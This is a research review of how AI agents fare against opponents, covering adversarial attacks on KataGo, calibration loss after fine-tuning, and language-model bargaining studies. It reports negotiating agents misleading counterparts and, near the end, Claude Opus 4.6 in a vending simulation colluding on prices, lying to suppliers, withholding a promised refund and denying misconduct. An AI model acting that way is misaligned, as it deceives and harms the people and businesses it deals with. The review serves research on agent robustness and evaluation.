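Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this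 program from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top human players.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
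| Nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This rule rarely affects the best move in ordinary games, so self-play provides little practice with it. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

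The nine rounds gave partial protection. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker rarely won once the program used 4,096 visits. But the last attacker in the series, which had used 26% as much compute as the program, still won 42% of games when the program used far more visits than that. Its ring looks much like the earlier ones to a human and is no harder for a human to defend against.

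Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist a known one, which suggests that a defender who could produce varied opponents much faster might do better. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change the program while someone is trying to exploit it, and training methods that keep a population of strategies, such as the method Lanctot and colleagues used to reduce dependence on familiar partners.

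### A gap in experience or a failure to generalise

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and that self-play is a likely one, because an opponent that reasons identically may discourage exploration. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates both conclusions. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games, then tested both on 24 of the cyclic attacker's games. The measured probability of a successful attack was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the hybrid.

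The convolutional network showed the same weakness even though it had never trained by self-play. Strong human players differ from one another more than copies of a program do, but they also seldom build giant rings against each other. The hybrid was trained on the same games and did much better, so the design of the network matters as well. But those 24 games came from an attack on KataGo, and a program can do much worse against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker at 512 visits, but it lost 78% to the retrained one, even with far more search.

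The weakness has probably persisted since these studies. KataGo gained a transformer network in 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. However, AI Sensei sells Go analysis, and its claim is about ordinary games. In August, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that the Chinese champion Ke Jie had described beating top programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving them nine handicap stones. His account fits the cyclic attack but does not establish which versions are still vulnerable to it.

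Single-agent training cannot explain KataGo's failure, because every training game included an opponent that played to win and kept improving. Distribution shift explains the failure only in the sense that KataGo had faced too few kinds of opponent, and adversarial selection then found one it had not faced. Even that explanation is incomplete, because nine rounds against ring-building attackers taught KataGo to resist particular versions of the attack but not to handle rings in general, which an amateur can learn from a few examples.

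### What carries over to language models

Competitive training is better than none. In a fighting game described in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained in single-player mode was easier for a newly trained opponent to exploit than almost all the agents trained with two players. But human testers could beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment. Among language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training against attackers that kept learning protected better against unseen malicious instructions than training against frozen attackers.

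Training a language model by having copies of it haggle or debate should therefore improve its results against opponents that haggle or argue like those copies. Win rates from that training are a poor measure of how exploitable the model is. To measure exploitability, a developer has to freeze the finished model and train a new opponent against it. Even if that opponent fails, it may only have been too weak to find an exploit.

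There is good reason not to apply the Go results directly to cooperative settings. In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, perfect play leaves an opponent nothing to exploit, so being exploitable is always a fault. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in cooperative activities such as driving. Any pedestrian can stop a careful driver by stepping into the road, but nobody would want to train the driver not to stop. A language model that shares information with colleagues can be exploited in the same way.

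KataGo's weights were fixed and it kept no memory between games, so a trick that worked once could work indefinitely. A language model's weights are usually fixed between updates too, but the model can react to what happens within a conversation, and its operator can spot a repeated trick and block it. The model's training data also covers many kinds of deception, while KataGo was trained only on its own play.

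Finally, training the attacking program took an enormous number of practice games and unrestricted use of KataGo's network. A company can deny outsiders such access, but this protects its system less than it might seem to. The Go expert needed only records of the attacking program's games to beat other programs that it had never trained against. Someone could likewise develop a trick on a freely downloadable language model and try it on a closed one.

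## Predictions and stated confidence before and after fine-tuning

Unlike KataGo, a fine-tuned language model has an earlier version with wider experience, the base model, to compare it with. If single-agent fine-tuning damages a model's expectations of other agents, the base model should predict those agents better than the fine-tuned model does.

### Predicting people's choices in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a fine-tuned version from the same developer. The researchers gave the models records of games up to a point where a person had to choose, then extracted the probability each model assigned to each option. The test covered 10,050 human choices.

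In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product in each of 20 rounds and the buyer decides whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller alternate price offers. The last group consists of ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

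Shapira and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and what people did. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well or either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

| What the models predicted | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the fine-tuned model did better |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups of repeated games | 213 | 22 |
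| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| One-shot games with two options each | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning rewards answers human raters approve of, so the model comes to predict how people ought to behave. This helps where people behave roughly as game theory prescribes. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62, and the fine-tuned models' predictions were usually closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were. After a few rounds, though, people start to return favours, bluff and take revenge.

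The mathematics of reinforcement learning suggests how this could happen. If training maximises a reward r but penalises the model for drifting from its original probabilities π₀, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a 30% chance to a vengeful reply and 70% to a conciliatory one, and the raters' preference for the conciliatory reply is worth 2β. Training then cuts the vengeful reply to about 5%. Strictly, the formula describes what the model itself will write. The explanation also needs the shift to carry over to the model's predictions about somebody else, which is plausible but which the formula does not show.

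Prompt format does not explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one whether both versions received the same plain text or the fine-tuned model's chat format. Changing the instructions also did little to help the fine-tuned models. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it assigned a selfish persona. This is evidence against the idea that a fine-tuned model only needs to be told what sort of person it is dealing with. The advantage of base models also grew with model size, so a lack of general capability is unlikely to be the cause.

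The distribution-shift account fits well with when fine-tuned models start to do worse than base models. This happens once the other player's choices depend on the players' earlier interactions, and single-agent fine-tuning leaves out that kind of experience. But biased raters could produce the same pattern even if training included many other agents.

Evidence from outside games favours a broader cause. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how much probability models gave to the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, involve no other agent. Fine-tuned models predicted people's responses less well than their base models did in every domain, and the loss was largest in language and reasoning tasks. The average loss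 was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

However, a model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on records of human choices predicted people better than before, even on new tasks (by 0.28 standard deviations). So fine-tuning does not necessarily make a model worse at predicting people, and the content of the training data matters, as the distribution-shift account implies.

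Neither study settles how well fine-tuned models predict other AI agents. The correlation that Shapira and colleagues used also doesn't measure calibration. A model that predicted half the true probability every time would have a perfect correlation and still be badly miscalibrated.

### Overconfidence about ordinary questions

Fine-tuning usually worsens calibration, even when no other agent is involved. In an early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that the match was much worse after fine-tuning.

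In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same in six newer pairs of open models, which answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% for the base models to 73% for the fine-tuned models in their usual chat format, but the Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.23. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 percentage points to 22. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning and a smaller part from the chat format.

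These questions have no co-players, so a change in co-players cannot explain the damage. A simpler explanation is that training rewards confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Reward models in RLHF also tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, according to earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite.

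In their own experiments, they showed fine-tuned models an answer, presented as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. An agent with this bias would give too much weight to its own conclusions when another agent disagreed.

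Base models are also an imperfect standard. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found them well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested ten models' confidence against an opponent in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Both sides gave their opening speeches simultaneously, so neither had yet seen the other's case.

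Only one side can win, so the bets should average 50. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75.

This shows overconfidence without needing to establish who won, which matters because the AI judges often disagreed. If both debaters say 83%, their average Brier score is 0.36 whichever wins, worse than the 0.25 they would get if both said 50%.

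Different models might have good reason to expect different results, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate their own copies. They varied what they told the models:

| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| The same, with both sides seeing the bets | 63.5 | 74.2 |
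| Copies, told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

In another test, models were prompted to consider both why they might win and why their opponent might. Their confidence then rose by only 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1. The models could evidently take the opponent into account, but mostly didn't unless prompted. This resembles the fault of having the right information and not using it, except that here the information should have changed the forecast itself.

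The experiment cannot show that the error came from fine-tuning with cooperative users, who seldom argue the other side of a motion, because all ten models were chat or reasoning models and there was no base model for comparison. Prasad and Nguyen mention RLHF only as one possible cause. They also cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at about 65% on average, so the models could have learned overconfidence from human writing. A bias towards their own words, like the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, would also make two identical debaters overconfident, so the cause need not be a lack of practice against opponents.

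*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports a more extreme case with the same limitation. In Joshi's chess variant, a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but each side can secretly transfer royal status to another piece. Each turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. Players presumably leave their royal piece exposed less often than others, so captures are an unusually hard test, though a calibrated player would allow for that. Joshi did not test a base model, and the opponent was a fixed program that did not try to exploit the model's beliefs.

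### What the training rewards

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found that practice with opponents can improve a model's play while leaving its forecasts poor, which suggests that lack of practice is not the main problem. The models played a repeated hide-and-seek game with two options. The seeker gains a point by matching the opponent's choice and loses one otherwise, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Some opponents were programs that learn from the model's past choices, and the researchers could read off the exact probability of each program's next move.

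Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on records of these games, labelled with the action to take, improved its play against one adaptive opponent. As seeker, it had lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds before the training and gained 2.3 afterwards. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version, trained to write out its view of the opponent's strategy before acting, also played better. In a small test on six games, the mean squared error of that version's forecasts fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131, still much worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always answering 50%.

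Xie and colleagues then trained the model on the opponents' true probabilities. Its forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. When the model had to infer these from the game so far, its error was about 0.05, and further training without the descriptions reduced it to 0.034. Training that scored forecasts directly therefore produced the best forecasts, but the model still had difficulty inferring what kind of opponent it faced. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, also made better forecasts and choices when the researchers supplied the opponent's beliefs than when it had to infer them.

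The effect of training on solo tasks depends on the reward in the same way. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages. With a reward for correct answers only, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the Brier score improved from 0.53 to 0.37.

The Brier score improved on the trained task only because more of the answers were correct, not because the model was better calibrated. The training apparently left the model claiming near-certainty about everything. A model that always claims to be 100% sure has a Brier score equal to its error rate, and the score on the trained task matched the error rate of 37%. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the Brier score worsened from 0.41 to 0.46, again matching the error rate.

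The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is to reward accurate confidence too:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability accurately. In this experiment, which involved no other agents, training with this reward gave a Brier score of 0.21 on both the trained task and the others, and accuracy on the trained task was almost the same (62.1%).

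The first term of the reward is essential because a model can achieve a good Brier score while getting almost every answer wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone. On one set of mathematics problems, the model answered fewer than 2% correctly but achieved a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005, because it gave its wrong answers almost no chance of being correct.

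### Passing confidence to another agent

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of reward and then added a second agent. In its system, MASCAL, one agent passes another its answer and a probability that the answer is correct. All the agents started as Qwen3-8B, which had already been fine-tuned, so the first row below does not describe a base model.

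| Further training | Multi-hop questions: accuracy | Brier score | Mathematics: accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.07% | 0.3689 | 60.41% | 0.3726 |
| One agent, correctness only | 50.47% | 0.4275 | 72.77% | 0.2513 |
| One agent, correctness and calibration | 52.97% | 0.2119 | 73.11% | 0.0847 |
| Two agents sharing calibrated confidence | 59.00% | 0.1947 | 78.69% | 0.0816 |

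Training for correctness made the agent more accurate on multi-hop questions, which require finding and combining several facts, but worsened its Brier score. It improved both measures on mathematics and logic problems. On logic problems, accuracy rose from 62% to 72% and the Brier score fell from 0.347 to 0.195. Most of the improvement in the mathematics Brier score probably came from the agent having fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about, since an agent that was always certain would have scored 0.27.

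Adding calibration to the single agent's reward roughly halved its Brier score on multi-hop questions and cut it by two thirds in mathematics. Its scores were then close to the two-agent system's, so most of the lost calibration can be recovered without including another agent in training.

The gain in accuracy did require a second agent. A single agent's confidence doesn't change its answer, but in Fan and colleagues' system, the second agent searched more or was more likely to revise the answer when the first agent reported low confidence. Two agents that passed on answers but were trained only for correctness got 47.5% of the multi-hop questions right, which was worse than one agent working alone. Calibration training raised this to 53.3%, passing on the confidence as well raised it to 55.5%, and extra training on the decisions that depended on that confidence raised it to 59.0%.

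The second agent relied on the first agent's confidence in a way that suited the partner it had trained with. When the researchers replaced that confidence with random numbers, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.3% on multi-hop questions and from 78.7% to 73.1% in mathematics, where hiding the number lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. This is co-player shift on a small scale, and here it came from multi-agent training. The second agent had trained only with a partner whose confidence was informative, even though that partner was sometimes wrong.

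## Language models bargaining against each other

Bargaining tests how a model uses its knowledge of another agent. One common explanation for poor results is that training to please users has made language models concede too readily. This is a simple form of the distribution-shift account.

### From pleasing users to giving way

The proposed mechanism is that RLHF trains models on people's comparisons of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This training produces *sycophancy*, a tendency to match what a user believes or wants even when another answer would be better. The model then treats a seller or rival like a user, accepting their framing and conceding too early.

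In the basic task in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, by Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If each takes the good it values more, each gets 200 points. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150, so together they get 75% of the possible total. Two small Llama models, each negotiating with its own copy, captured 75% to 76% on average when they talked freely and reached a deal. A fixed format for offers raised this to 84% for the larger model but hardly helped the smaller one. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest sycophancy as a possible cause of their results, citing earlier research that links it to preference data, but they did not test whether it carries over to bargaining.

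These results are weak evidence of sycophancy. Conceding transfers value from one side to the other, whereas an even split in this task leaves both sides 50 points worse off. Albayaydh and Zhao measured only the total, which cannot show who conceded. In their free-form instructions, they also asked for a division "you both find acceptable", which encourages an even split. However, their sample code delivers the counterpart's messages in the slot normally reserved for the user, as the maze experiments did, which makes sycophancy more plausible.

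### Hard openings and quick concessions

Better evidence of costly concessions comes from a Yale-led study of 15,000 simulated negotiations, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). Each of five models negotiated with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. Each side had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. For 400 of the 600 products, some price would benefit both sides, and for the other 200, the right result was no deal. The seller posted a price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to agree.

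The table shows each model's average share of the available gain, which is the gap between the two limits. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded fast enough to close 96% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer, where it conceded the most per round and reached the fewest deals of any buyer (86%). Excess agreeableness could explain the concessions but not the low deal rate, since an agent eager to please should have reached the most deals. As a seller, Gemini did about as well as GPT-4.1.

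Negotiations over products with no mutually beneficial price gave stronger evidence that sellers were giving in. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, although their instructions prohibited it. With every other buyer, sellers did this at most 0.4% of the time on average. If poor arithmetic were the only cause, sellers should have had similar losses against the other buyers, though o3 may have given them more chances to make mistakes.

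Bergemann and colleagues attribute such failures to pretraining that rewards "fluency and agreeableness", but they don't test this. Pretraining only rewards predicting text, so if training causes these failures, fine-tuning is the more likely source.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models to bargain, first on records of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 22% to 41% after the first stage and fell to 20% after the second. The 14B seller's deal rate fell from 97% to 49% and then rose to 99%. Reinforcement learning against another agent had made the models more willing to concede. The researchers attribute this to a reward that gave nothing for walking away, even when that was the right choice.

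However, bargaining softly can be the better policy. Before training, the 14B seller reached a deal in nearly every negotiation and got 39% of the gain in those deals, or about 38% overall. After the first stage of training, it got at most 68% of the gain when it reached a deal, but it did so in only half of its negotiations, so its overall share was at most 34%.

Being warm is also different from conceding on price. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes an AI negotiation tournament in which warmth was associated with better outcomes, while aggressive agents reached more impasses.

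In other studies, models were too rigid. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models took extreme positions within the range of possible agreements, whatever their leverage, while people adapted. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a deal with a deliberately stubborn seller only 6.6% of the time. A much smaller model trained to negotiate reached one 40% of the time and gained more on average.

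### Knowing what the buyer wants

A bargainer that knows the other side's priorities should be able to trade things it hardly values for things it wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with a car buyer and seller, both played by Qwen3-235B. The two negotiated ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each had private weights for them. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. An agent scored 0 if the deal was no better for it than walking away, and 1 if it got everything it wanted.

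| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted made completed deals better for the buyer and worse for the seller. If failed negotiations count as zero, the information lowered the seller's average score from 0.39 to 0.31 and hardly changed the buyer's (0.57 and 0.56). Overall, it therefore hurt the seller without clearly helping the buyer.

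The agents had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers correctly identified more than 70% of the priorities they attributed to the seller in their written reasoning. Sellers used their knowledge mainly to concede to the buyer's preferences, and seldom gained on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different car models or interiors, sellers who conceded got almost the same final price as sellers who didn't.

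Suppose a dealer offers a car for $30,000 without an extended warranty. The warranty would cost the dealer $300, and the dealer knows it is worth $1,000 to the buyer. Adding it for an extra $600 would leave the dealer $300 better off and the buyer $400 better off. An accommodating dealer sees that the buyer wants the warranty and adds it for free, which costs the dealer $300 and gives the buyer the full $1,000. The total gain is $700 either way, so a measure of joint efficiency would not reveal the dealer's mistake. If the dealer never mentions the warranty, neither side gets any of that gain.

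The final price also depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much price mattered to either of them.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making both agents state what they would give, what they would ask for in return, and the resulting package before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and did not bring deals any closer to the best available. In one negotiation, each side proposed a sensible package, but the two packages interfered with each other. In the warranty example, the dealer might ask $600 for the warranty, and the buyer might respond by offering $600 for a better interior, which is also a reasonable trade but doesn't build on the dealer's proposal.

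The same model was more accommodating as a seller than as a buyer, so a general tendency to please cannot fully explain its behavior. But serving a customer is closer to an assistant's usual work, so habits from fine-tuning might affect the model more when it sells. Text about shops could also have taught it that sellers oblige their customers.

### An advantage for the uninformed

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that a negotiator could even benefit from knowing less. Their buyers and sellers haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. There was always a price that would benefit both sides. In some negotiations, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew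 only its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

Bargaining theory usually predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. With five models, each playing against its own copy, the uninformed side took most of it:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
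| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Agents that did not know the other side's limit made bolder opening offers. For example, a buyer who knows only that the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 may open at $1.30, even if the true limit is $1.80. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's real limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. Informed agents also conceded more. The size of the advantage may depend on the ranges that the researchers chose.

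The informed agents also misled their counterparts. GPT-5.2 rated their truthfulness on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for misleading statements that are technically true. Uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A second AI judge used a different threshold for outright lies, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. Even so, the informed agents got the smaller share. Sycophancy might explain their soft offers, but it hardly explains their misleading claims.

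Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with two reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise its own gain. In the table, price changes are fractions of the gap between the two limits.

| Who learned | Who gained | Honesty (0–4) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, against the original seller | Buyer: price down by 0.45 | Buyer: down 0.35 | Buyer slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit |
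| Seller, against the original buyer | Seller: price up by 0.35 or 0.47 | Seller: down by up to 0.72 | With one algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit |
| Both, against each other | Mostly the seller | Seller: down 0.24 or 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit | Fewer deals, with the total gain down by up to 14 percentage points |

Training made the model bargain harder and less honestly, but did not make it more sceptical of what it was told. The original Qwen3-8B did not show the advantage for uninformed agents, so training cannot be said to have fixed informed agents' failure to benefit from what they know.

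The reward was a share of the gain, with zero for no deal, much like the reward that made Bergemann and colleagues' models softer, so the reward alone cannot explain why one group of models softened and the other hardened. The difference in opponents is a likely reason, because holding out probably earns a higher reward against an untrained 8B model than against GPT-4.1. The two groups also started differently, since Bergemann and colleagues' models had already learned to hold out.

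### Recognising a saboteur

Agents can also fail to use what they know when several parties negotiate. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over a series of 20 projects. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried those ratings into the next game. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

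By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82% of assessments. But the ratings alone never significantly increased the number of agreements, even though every game contained a deal acceptable to all the honest agents. The saboteur was likely to vote no, so a deal needed the votes of all four honest agents, and they accepted one another's worthwhile proposals only 48% to 60% of the time. If the three honest agents other than the proposer each accept half the time, independently, only one proposal in eight passes. Some agents rejected acceptable deals because they expected the saboteur's vote to block them anyway.

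Explicit advice on how to use the ratings helped Grok. In games with one hard bargainer among the honest agents, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without ratings to as much as 68.5% with ratings and advice. To check whether the advice had just produced better ratings, Sarker and colleagues gave advised agents the ratings that unadvised agents had formed. Agreement was still 17 to 31 percentage points higher than without the advice. When every rating was fixed at 0.5, agreement reached only 49% with the same advice, so the agents also needed the information about the hard bargainer. The advice made little difference to Gemini, although Gemini formed more accurate ratings than Grok.

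This is a clear case of agents failing to act on correct beliefs. It is hard to call it excess agreeableness, since the honest agents rejected too many good deals. Part of the reason is that the prompts told one or two of them to bargain hard.

### What a comparison with base models would add

Excess agreeableness best explains the sellers who gave things away and those who sold below their limit under pressure from o3. A missing skill better explains the even splits, the failed trade packages and the rejected deals, because both sides ended up worse off than they could have been. Neither explanation fits the informed agents in the haggling games well, since they used deception as hard bargainers do but made soft offers.

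General capability also affects how well models bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models gained more in supply-chain bargaining and more reliably avoided contracts that would lose them money. *PieArena* (2026), which collected 167 negotiation sessions at a business school, reports that leading models now negotiate at the level of MBA students. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. These findings suggest that some of the faults may disappear as models improve, but they do not show whether fine-tuning caused those faults.

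None of the five main bargaining studies compared a fine-tuned model with its base model. Bergemann and colleagues and Miceli-Barone and colleagues both call Qwen3-8B "base", although it had already been fine-tuned. A proper comparison would follow one model family from pretraining through training on demonstrations to preference training. Base models may struggle to follow a bargaining protocol, but researchers could show every version the same unfinished negotiation and measure the probability each one gives to accepting, refusing or asking for something in return, much as Shapira and colleagues did with human choices.

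If preference training causes the concessions, the probability of accepting a poor offer should rise sharply after that training, and the rise should be larger when the other side pleads or complains than when it makes the same offer without comment. If the problem is a missing skill, the base model should be as bad as the fine-tuned model at asking for something in return. The direction of any change is hard to predict, since fine-tuned models cooperated less than base models in *Coopshift*'s repeated games.

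An easier test would move the counterpart's messages out of the user turn and label them as an opponent's. If a model then concedes less in response to the same words, it had probably been treating its opponent as a user.

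## Claude models trained with and without adversarial agents

The bargaining models trained against other agents were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic has made a comparable change to a leading commercial model, though not as a controlled experiment. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly to withstand adversarial agents, then left that training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Both versions ran the same simulated business, among suppliers and rivals with their own goals. This comparison is the closest there is to a test of the distribution-shift account on a frontier model.

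### A simulated year in business

The business is a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original test, examined whether a model could stay coherent over more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each job was simple, such as ordering stock, setting prices or paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because the model forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

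The testing company Andon Labs later built a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs the machine for one simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds its own suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. Every action, including answering a complaint, uses up simulated time.

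In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales. A model can also report a competitor for unfair behaviour.

The instructions strongly emphasise profit. In the solo version, the model is told that only its final balance counts and that it is expected to "do what it takes to maximize profits". In the Arena games with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, models were told to maximise their profits relative to their competitors' and that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year.

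### Cartels, refunds and a captive competitor

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on Vending-Bench 2, partly through behavior that worried its testers. Anthropic's system card for the model (the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests) lists price collusion, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and exploiting a competitor's desperate situation. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a $3.50 refund, didn't send it, and then debated whether to pay, weighing the money against the time that further complaints would take. Futurism reported that in the Arena, the model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later.

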